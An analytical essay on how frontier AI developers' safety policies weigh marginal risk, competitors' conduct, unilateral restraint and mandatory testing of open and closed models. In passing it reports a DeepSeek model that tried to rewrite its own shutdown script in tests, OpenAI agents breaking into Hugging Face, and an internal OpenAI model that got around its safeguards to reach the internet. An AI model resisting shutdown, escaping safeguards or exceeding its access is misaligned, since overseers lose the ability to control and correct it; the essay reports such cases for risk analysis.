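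Version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026, keeps the new structure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as a response to a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic writes that this scenario has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

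Anthropic's safety policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters, access controls and security for the weights, and it expects to meet its industry recommendation.

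The gap between what Anthropic thinks developers need to do and what it promises to do itself is wider for models that could replace one of the few world-leading experts needed to design a new weapon. Anthropic thinks developers of such models would probably need security close to RAND's Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early.

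### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its safety policy requires the company to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. This makes a gradual build-up of risk easier to see.

Anthropic may still go ahead when the total is high. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by its small share of that risk, the report must also cover:

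1. how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
2. how the comparison affected its assessment;
3. what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building better ones;
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve the report. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

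This rule gives executives an incentive to describe marginal risk as a minor consideration. Suppose a report justifies a release by saying that the model gave novices little help in tests and that an open-weight model is nearly as good. If the test results were too uncertain to justify the release on their own, the decision depended on the comparison with the open-weight model, but a reader might not be able to tell that from the report. But the board and the trust receive every report after approval, and the trust can demand an outside review, so they have some chance of noticing.

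### Promises that depend on Anthropic's competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which Anthropic promises to do more.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
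| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

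A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research. The first two promises therefore do not require delaying a model whose only dangerous ability is helping people make weapons or hack.

They also leave out the case of a careless competitor that is close behind. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and expects an open-weight developer with weak safety measures to match it in six months. The second promise does not apply, because one competitor cannot make a strong safety argument. The first applies only if six months is too long to count as "soon", which the policy does not define. If "soon" meant within two months, Anthropic would have to delay for as long as it needed to contain the risk, up to four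 months. If "soon" meant within a year, it would not have to delay at all, even though it could have used its six-month lead to prepare.

Anthropic can always be more careful than its policy requires. It writes that it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

### Karnofsky's defence and the worry about excuses

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, argues that the old policy distorted the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required security that he thinks Anthropic could not achieve in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. Karnofsky expects more honest reports now that a worrying conclusion does not automatically have such serious consequences.

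Karnofsky also doubts that Anthropic would persuade anyone by pausing by itself. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and to make it easier for its competitors to raise money and hire staff. Some companies close behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity. He thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more believable from a company that is doing well in the race. He can imagine situations in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he does not think anyone can describe them well enough in advance to turn them into a commitment.

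Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first but became more positive. They prefer an honest policy to promises that a company will not keep. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they point out that the old exception would have tempted the company to claim that its marginal risk was small even when that was false.

Eleven other companies had adopted similar safety frameworks by early 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything like Anthropic's risk reports or published safety goals. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety work. And they argue that if collective action is the main problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

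Another objection is that the case for keeping Anthropic in the race assumes it will take more precautions than its competitors, so the case weakens if Anthropic drops a precaution to keep up with them. The ASL-3 commitment limits how much Anthropic can relax its precautions related to weapons, but for the most advanced models much depends on what Anthropic decides at the time.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

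The new approach can change the outcome even when companies want the same thing. Two companies may each be willing to pay for an expensive safeguard as long as the other does too. Under the old approach, both start with the safeguard and have no reason to drop it, but under the new one, both start without it and wait for the other to adopt it.

Anthropic's third promise partly solves this, because only one competitor has to go first. But Anthropic would not necessarily delay a model to catch up. Karnofsky would probably object to the example, since he thinks some companies near the frontier are not willing partners. If a competitor is unwilling, both approaches can lead to weak safeguards, though the old one takes longer to do so.

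### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical could create new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

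OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published in April of that year, introduced an exception. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to:

1. rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed;
2. publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
3. assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
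4. keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The announcement leaves the comparison in the last condition unfinished, but OpenAI presumably means more protective than the other developer's safeguards.

The second condition would require OpenAI to announce any use of the exception. OpenAI did not need the exception to release gpt-oss in August 2025, because it had judged that model to be below High. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced new monitoring rules that made its requirements stricter.

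The last condition offers little protection when the other model is open-weight. Anyone can remove that model's safeguards, so almost any filter on OpenAI's service would be more protective. This leaves the third condition as the main limit.

The earlier invented example shows how that condition could work. When the closed model's safeguards stop 90% of misuse and an open-weight model gives attackers a 0.4% chance of success, attackers succeed 4.6 times a year. If the closed model's developer weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 55%, attackers succeed 6.7 times a year. That is surely a meaningful increase, so OpenAI's exception should not allow the change. If the open-weight model is as good as the closed one, attackers succeed ten times a year with either level of safeguards, and the exception would allow the change.

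Nobody knows these percentages with much confidence, and OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful. A group of its safety leaders makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

OpenAI can use the exception only after another developer has released a dangerous system, so the exception does not let OpenAI weaken its safeguards first. But if the least careful developer weakens its safeguards again, OpenAI could do so again too.

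The exception is harder to justify for accidents. One developer's accidents happen in addition to another's, so a competitor's carelessness is a poor reason to weaken protection against them. This applies to AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research, which is one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework.

### The European exemption for weaker models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code's basic rule is that a developer may go ahead with a model only after determining that its large-scale risks are acceptable in absolute terms. But two parts of the code also involve comparisons with other models.

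Developers who sign the code must protect their models' weights from theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The redundancy argument works well here, because a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free.

The exemption expands whenever someone publishes a better open-weight model. If a closed model scores 78 on a test and the best open-weight model scores 70, the developer has to protect the closed one. That duty ends when an open-weight model that scores 79 comes out. Open-weight models are three to ten months behind closed ones, so the legal duty to protect a closed model could end within a year of its release.

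However, a single score doesn't show that open-weight models trail by more in some abilities, such as writing exploits, than in others. A closed model could be worse than a downloadable one at most things and still be better at hacking, which would make it well worth stealing. The exemption makes most sense if "inferior" means inferior in every dangerous ability.

The other comparison lets a developer skip certain steps, such as having outside experts evaluate its model, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the code's full process and been found to have acceptable risks, or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know enough about it to make the comparison.

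A competitor's reckless new release would not qualify as a reference, so it could not lower the standard. Models from before July 2025 may never have had a comparable assessment, but they are much less capable than today's models.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek faces this question as a developer that normally publishes its weights. On December 3, 2026, it released a 12-page summary of its policy for managing large-scale risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best open-weight models and the leading closed ones.

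Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes the three resulting tiers:

- **L1:** The model is below the strongest current open-weight models. DeepSeek can publish the weights after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight models but is below the leading closed ones. DeepSeek has to compare its risks with "red lines" that it must not cross, reduce those risks and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
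- **L3:** The model matches or exceeds the leading closed models. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if the analysis shows a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, which it must record in writing.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the tier is set separately for each area rather than by a model's overall ranking. A model that trails in general but leads in biology therefore gets the stricter treatment for biology. This avoids the difficulty with the word "inferior" in the European code.

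DeepSeek must also turn off its own service's filters when it tests models intended for open release. Shortly before the policy came out, the safety organisation Concordia AI tested a DeepSeek model with and without these filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters and 40% of the time without them.

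DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits, but made-up scores make the tiers easier to follow. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 70 in one risk area and the best closed model scores 80. DeepSeek has candidates that score 69, 74 and 80, and later develops one that scores 73. The committee approves the model that scored 74, and DeepSeek publishes it.

| Candidate's score | Tier before the release | Tier after the release |
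|---|---|---|
| 69 | L1 | L1 |
| 73 | L2 | L1 |
| 74 | L2 | (released) |
| 80 | L3 | L3 |

The release raises the limit for ordinary treatment from 70 to 74, so a model that scores 73 no longer needs the committee's approval. The limit would rise by the same amount if another company released a model that scored 74, even if that company had done no safety testing.

Closed developers can move the other limit. If a closed model that scores 90 goes on sale, a candidate that scores 80 drops from L3 to L2. But if the developer keeps the 90-scoring model private, the limit may stay at 80, because, according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's closed comparison group consists of models that outsiders can access through an API, which lets their own software use the model. Withholding a closed model could then subject DeepSeek's best models to stricter rules. It is less clear whether a model like Mythos,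 which only selected organisations can use, would count.

DeepSeek's red lines should stop its own L2 and L3 releases from raising the limits indefinitely. Suppose the red line is a score of 85. DeepSeek would not publish a model that scores 86, even if closed models score 95. But if another company publishes an open-weight model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model becomes L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without the special analysis that higher tiers require.

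DeepSeek's policy includes some protections against this. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek will not release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. It must also record both the model's marginal contribution to a risk and the cumulative contribution, so decision-makers should at least see how much risk has built up. The policy's effect will depend on whether they ever stop a release because of the cumulative figure.

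The tiers are a reasonable guide to misuse but a much worse one to loss of control. An attacker who already has the model at 90 gains little from the one at 86. But suppose the best open-weight model tries to avoid shutdown 40% of the time, and DeepSeek's new model does so 35% of the time. The new model may count as L1 for that behaviour, but each copy that someone runs can still cause its own accident. The new model reduces the danger only if people use it in place of the worse one.

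DeepSeek also judges its own models. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, policy and technical teams, and it may invite outside experts. The staff who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. DeepSeek promises to explain its reasons for each release, but ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models.

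### One careless release under four rules

If another company published an open-weight model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, and its safeguards were easy to remove, the four rules would lead to different responses.

| Rule | What a developer could then relax | What it would still have to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Future safeguards beyond its own promises | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and report the absolute risk | Its executives, with the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
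| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards required for High or Critical models | Meet the four conditions | Its leadership, advised by internal safety leaders |
| European code | Protection against theft for models inferior to the new one | Keep the overall risk acceptable | The developer, under European supervision |
| DeepSeek's policy | Special analysis and committee approval for models below the new one in that area | Pass an ordinary assessment and avoid unacceptable risks | Its own staff |

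Anthropic's rule sets the firmest minimum protections against biological weapons. If an open-weight model were as capable as Claude, the filters might mostly burden honest users, but they would already be in place if a later version of Claude could do more. The rule also keeps Anthropic from relaxing its protections in response to a competitor's model that turns out to be less capable than it seemed.

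OpenAI's and DeepSeek's rules take more account of what attackers can already do. This helps if the developer compares models accurately, but a mistaken comparison does harm. Each company has a commercial reason to overestimate how dangerous its competitors' models are, because that gives it more freedom to release its own. Companies can also change their rules. Anthropic revised version 3.0 of its policy four times between February and July 2026, mostly to clarify thresholds and adjust how it reports and reviews risks. Anthropic's board must approve changes and the company must publish them, but outsiders cannot veto them. The European code has more force because the law behind it applies without the developer's consent.

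Rules that allow weaker protection are also easier to trigger than rules that demand stronger protection. A company can establish that a competitor has released a dangerous model without safeguards by downloading the model and testing it. The second promise in Anthropic's appendix would become binding only if Anthropic had strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including models that those companies use only internally. Karnofsky acknowledges that this evidence is very hard to get. Companies could make it easier to get by letting independent evaluators examine their internal models and safeguards and publish the findings.

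## Whether other developers follow an example of restraint

The redundancy argument depends on other developers behaving the same way whether or not one company shows restraint. If some of them copy that restraint, it can also reduce the harm from models the company does not control. This would help most if developers of open-weight models copied it, because attackers turn to those models when closed ones refuse.

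### How an example could spread

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei explains how he expects Anthropic's conduct to make its competitors safer, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". Once Anthropic publishes its safety methods, other companies can adopt them. A good reputation also attracts staff, and companies that lose those people have a reason to change. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few people do this, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

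The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this tactic, but he cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that job candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic might exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. Competitors would then overestimate the practice's value in recruiting.

An example can also show that developers can afford restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Even a competitor that doesn't care about looking responsible might copy a precaution that costs little. Published tests also make precautions cheaper, because a small developer can run a test somebody else designed.

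Pressure from staff probably works best among the big American companies, which recruit many of the same people. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter asking the US government to help pace AI development, and The AI Daily Brief lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. A Chinese developer is unlikely to lose many recruits to Anthropic, so it has less reason to worry about what they think of its safety practices. It could still use published tests, or copy a precaution that had put little burden on another company.

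### Copying a competitor or preparing for the law

Anthropic claims some credit for the spread of safety frameworks. It published its own in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Some companies also built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic also says these voluntary policies helped inform early AI rules, including laws in California and New York and the European code of practice.

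Companies can also adopt similar policies because they face the same law. Imitation is the more likely explanation if they act soon after the first company does and well before any legal deadline, if companies not subject to the law also act, or if they copy details that no law requires. Another sign of imitation would be other companies dropping a precaution after the first company does, even though the law has not changed.

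OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the American and European rules existed, which suggests that they were at least partly imitating Anthropic. But they may have expected regulation, or reached similar conclusions about the dangers on their own. Many later changes look more like compliance. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

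The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. OpenAI added its exception for cases where competitors are careless ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so OpenAI cannot have been copying that rewrite. Competition probably pushed both companies to weaken their pledges.

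Writing a framework costs a company little, but pausing can cost it a great deal. This may be why frameworks spread and the pledges to pause did not last. Anthropic admits that its danger thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks, because its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act.

### Low grades for open-weight developers

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The risk assessment grade covers how well a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether it lets outsiders test its models.

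| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The four companies that failed risk assessment all publish open-weight models. Closed developers had been publishing frameworks and test reports for nearly three years, evidently without persuading these four to do comparable testing in public. Since the index's winter 2025 edition, Meta's overall grade had risen, while those of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek had fallen. Some of the decline may be because the index now also considers safety incidents and military use.

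The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing will get low grades, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. But defenders get no warning from secret tests, and they had no published tests of GLM-5.2's hacking abilities when Z.ai released it.

DeepSeek had no published framework when the experts graded it, but it released a summary of its three-tier policy on December 3. It is very unlikely to have written a 12-page document in response to Anthropic's announcement three days earlier. It may have learned from older Western frameworks, but Chinese regulation is another plausible cause. The institute thinks DeepSeek's rating largely reflects China's regulatory environment rather than the company's leadership on safety. A refusal by DeepSeek to publish a model it could have released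 profitably would be better evidence of restraint.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls.

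In its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai says it used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made all the improvements in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to carry out tasks. During this work, hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", and the new model scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting flaws. Z.ai must have expected some improvement, though, because it had tried to distil hacking skills from American models.

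Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on the evening of August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, quotes Z.ai as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai also published the model's scores on CyberGym, which tests a model's ability to find software flaws, and on ExploitBench, which CAISI had used to test GLM-5.2 in July. The scores don't show what the partners found during the two weeks, or what result would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

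The delay resembles Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview four months earlier, when Anthropic also gave selected defenders access first. Z.ai may have copied the idea. It may also have wanted to reassure governments or get publicity, since warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises the model.

Two weeks is too short to prevent much harm directly. If withholding a model prevents six successful attacks a year, as in the earlier invented example, a two-week delay prevents about 0.23. TechNode reported on August 27 that Z.ai had already released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model that the delay did not cover. After the main model's release, organisations had to pass a security review only if they had annual revenue above $10 billion and wanted to offer the model as a service.

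A leading open-weight developer had publicly accepted that hacking ability could be a reason to delay a release. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available. If developers get criticism rather than credit for a short delay, they have less reason to try a longer one.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

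Amodei's November essay announced more costly measures. The best known is a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic had postponed it for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic might extend it in January.

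Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not yet good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying this had pushed back some launches. Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

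The third measure, which Anthropic calls an experiment, affects AI research. Whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to make future models more capable.

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

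Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead of its nearest competitor would lose half its lead if it made no progress for six weeks.

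The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. He notes that Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Anthropic can also keep improving models that have already finished pretraining. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking without a new base model.

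The shorter 14-day wait could have a larger effect, because it would apply to one model after another. If Anthropic kept up this wait while AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, the group estimates that AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. These estimates come from a model of events that have never happened, so they are much less certain than the length of the wait. The group also favours a much stronger slowdown than Amodei does.

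Amodei and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because he was describing how long the delay is in a commercial race and they were estimating how much it slows the development of dangerous capabilities. The six weeks could also give Anthropic time to make its weights harder to steal, even if the next model arrives only a few days late.

Outsiders have little way of knowing what Anthropic would have done without the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably speak out if the pause were a sham. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to that of its employees, so they may be able to check.

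### Whether restraint looks affordable

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company, which may encourage competitors to try something similar. However, one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price may also have reflected rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in codebreaking.

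Anthropic can also afford a longer delay than most developers. Its stock market debut on November 19 raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), and the company can keep selling its existing models. A much smaller developer such as Z.ai may not be able to delay a new model for as long. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale. Karpf argues that the public cannot rely on AI companies to restrain themselves, because their moral concerns conflict with their self-interest.

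### How competitors responded

OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposed shared rules rather than a matching delay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not specify the first limit, who would enforce the rules or the penalty for breaking them.

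Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it did so after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI therefore paused because of an accident, two months before Anthropic announced its delay. Someone who read only the two November essays might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had persuaded OpenAI to slow down.

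Leaders of other AI companies have been more willing to support a general slowdown than to start one. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed a slowdown after Amodei's September essay, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. In July, the Future of Life Institute had already criticised similar statements, which would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. No company had promised to stop first.

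A competitor may also suspect that a company's caution serves its own interests. Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl*, reports that developers accused Anthropic of interfering with competing AI projects, and that critics questioned whether its safeguards also protected its business. Competitors who share this suspicion are less likely to follow Anthropic's example.

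### Losing the position that makes an example persuasive

Amodei thinks the Race to the Top works best when Anthropic leads, but still works to some extent when it is behind. He acknowledges that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes instead that if Anthropic can set an example from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward, especially since he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

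Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing, as reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). Whether this justifies continuing depends on how likely the company is to lose its lead by pausing and how much worse the new front-runner would be.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrates the dilemma with an 80% chance of things going right if Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. Suppose a delay has a probability *L* of handing the lead to the competitor. If Anthropic keeps its lead, the extra care raises the chance of success by *d* percentage points. The delay improves the overall odds if:

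(1 − *L*) × *d* > *L* × 20

If the chance of losing the lead is 10%, the delay has to raise Anthropic's chance of success by more than 2.2 points to be worthwhile. If it is 50%, the delay has to add more than 20 points, which is impossible because Anthropic started at 80%. But if the competitor would be just as careful, there is no gap between the two companies' chances of success, and any real safety improvement justifies the delay. Every company has an incentive to believe that its competitors are less careful, so its estimate of this gap deserves suspicion.

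If the competitor delays by the same amount, Anthropic keeps its lead and both companies get the extra time. The AI Futures Project's estimate also suggests that Anthropic risked little by delaying pretraining, because a delay that slows progress by a few days is unlikely to erase a lead of several months. Pausing releases may be riskier because it gives customers a reason to switch.

Z.ai's experience may be a more useful example for open-weight developers than Anthropic's. IT之家 reports that GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 for first place among open-weight models on one general index. If Z.ai can delay releasing its weights without losing users, Moonshot and DeepSeek will learn more about what they would lose by showing restraint than they could from Anthropic, which has $81 billion in new funds.

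## Requiring tests of open and closed models alike

Few developers of open-weight models have voluntarily adopted the testing practices of companies that keep their models closed. Several proposals would require testing of every sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights. If such a rule worked everywhere, attackers who could not use a restricted closed model could not download an untested model of similar ability instead.

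### Amodei's proposal and the industry letter

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares advanced AI models to airplanes and proposes that they too should have to pass technical tests. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four dangers and with protections against political favouritism.

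A month later, American officials were reportedly considering a ban on US companies using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants the same tests for capable open and closed models, with an exemption for less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, but he wants tests to determine whether they are.

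Amodei was also answering the July 24 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it and counts 235 signatory companies as of August 2. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined within days although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories include NVIDIA, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, and Fireworks AI and Together AI, which earn money by running open-weight models for customers.

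The signatories argue that open weights lower prices and keep customers from depending on one supplier. If everyone relied on a few closed models, a break-in or failure at one company could affect many customers at once. Outsiders can also inspect open weights for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories want governments to give startups and researchers more computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" that would push development overseas.

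Amodei agrees about competition and customer control, but he disputes that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology.

Someone could support both the letter and mandatory testing. The signatories oppose prohibiting open weights, and they ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If a harm counts as demonstrated when a test shows that a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, the signatories and Amodei could back the same law. If only actual attacks count, the protections would come after people had downloaded the weights. OpenAI signed the letter and, in September, asked Congress for mandatory rules based on models' abilities. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment and evaluations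 before deployment among the company's requests.

### Applying one limit to two kinds of model

A fair rule would set the same limit on harm for open and closed models, which means allowing an open-weight model less dangerous ability. Suppose a government will accept at most *L* extra successful attacks a year from any one model. As before, *N* people attempt an attack and the safeguards stop a share *s* of misuse. The most uplift the model may give each attacker is then:

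maximum uplift = *L* / (*N* × (1 − *s*))

With 1,000 attackers and a limit of two extra successes, a closed model whose safeguards stop 90% of misuse can raise each remaining attacker's chance of success by up to 2 percentage points without exceeding the limit. An open-weight model whose safeguards stop nobody can raise it by only 0.2 points. If testers find that the closed model's safeguards stop just 10% of misuse, the most it can raise that chance falls to 0.22 points, almost the same as for the open model.

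The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.ai, also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. Z.ai publishes its own models' weights, so it is recommending a stricter standard for itself than for its closed competitors.

The tests would have to differ in several ways:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that count | Refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring | Only those that survive when users modify the weights |
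| Version to test | The model as customers get it, plus a version without refusals | The most dangerous version an attacker could make |
| If testers missed a danger | The developer can add filters or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

To find the most dangerous version of a model, testers would have to fine-tune it for harmful tasks, edit its weights directly and combine it with other models. They should assume a skilled attacker even though most users are unskilled, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and post the modified model for everyone else.

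Tests also need to leave a margin for later improvements. In about two months, Z.ai turned the base of GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Someone with similar skill and computing power might have gotten much of that improvement from GLM-5.2's published weights. Testing GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai released it would have missed that potential.

Mistaken approvals do more harm when the developer cannot reverse them. In the earlier invented example, an unrestricted model allows six extra successful attacks a year. If testers wrongly approve a closed model and discover the mistake after two months, its developer can withdraw it after one extra successful attack. An open-weight model could not be withdrawn, so it would allow 18 over three years if nothing else changed. A mistaken delay is easier to correct because the developer can publish the weights later, although honest users lose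 the benefits in the meantime.
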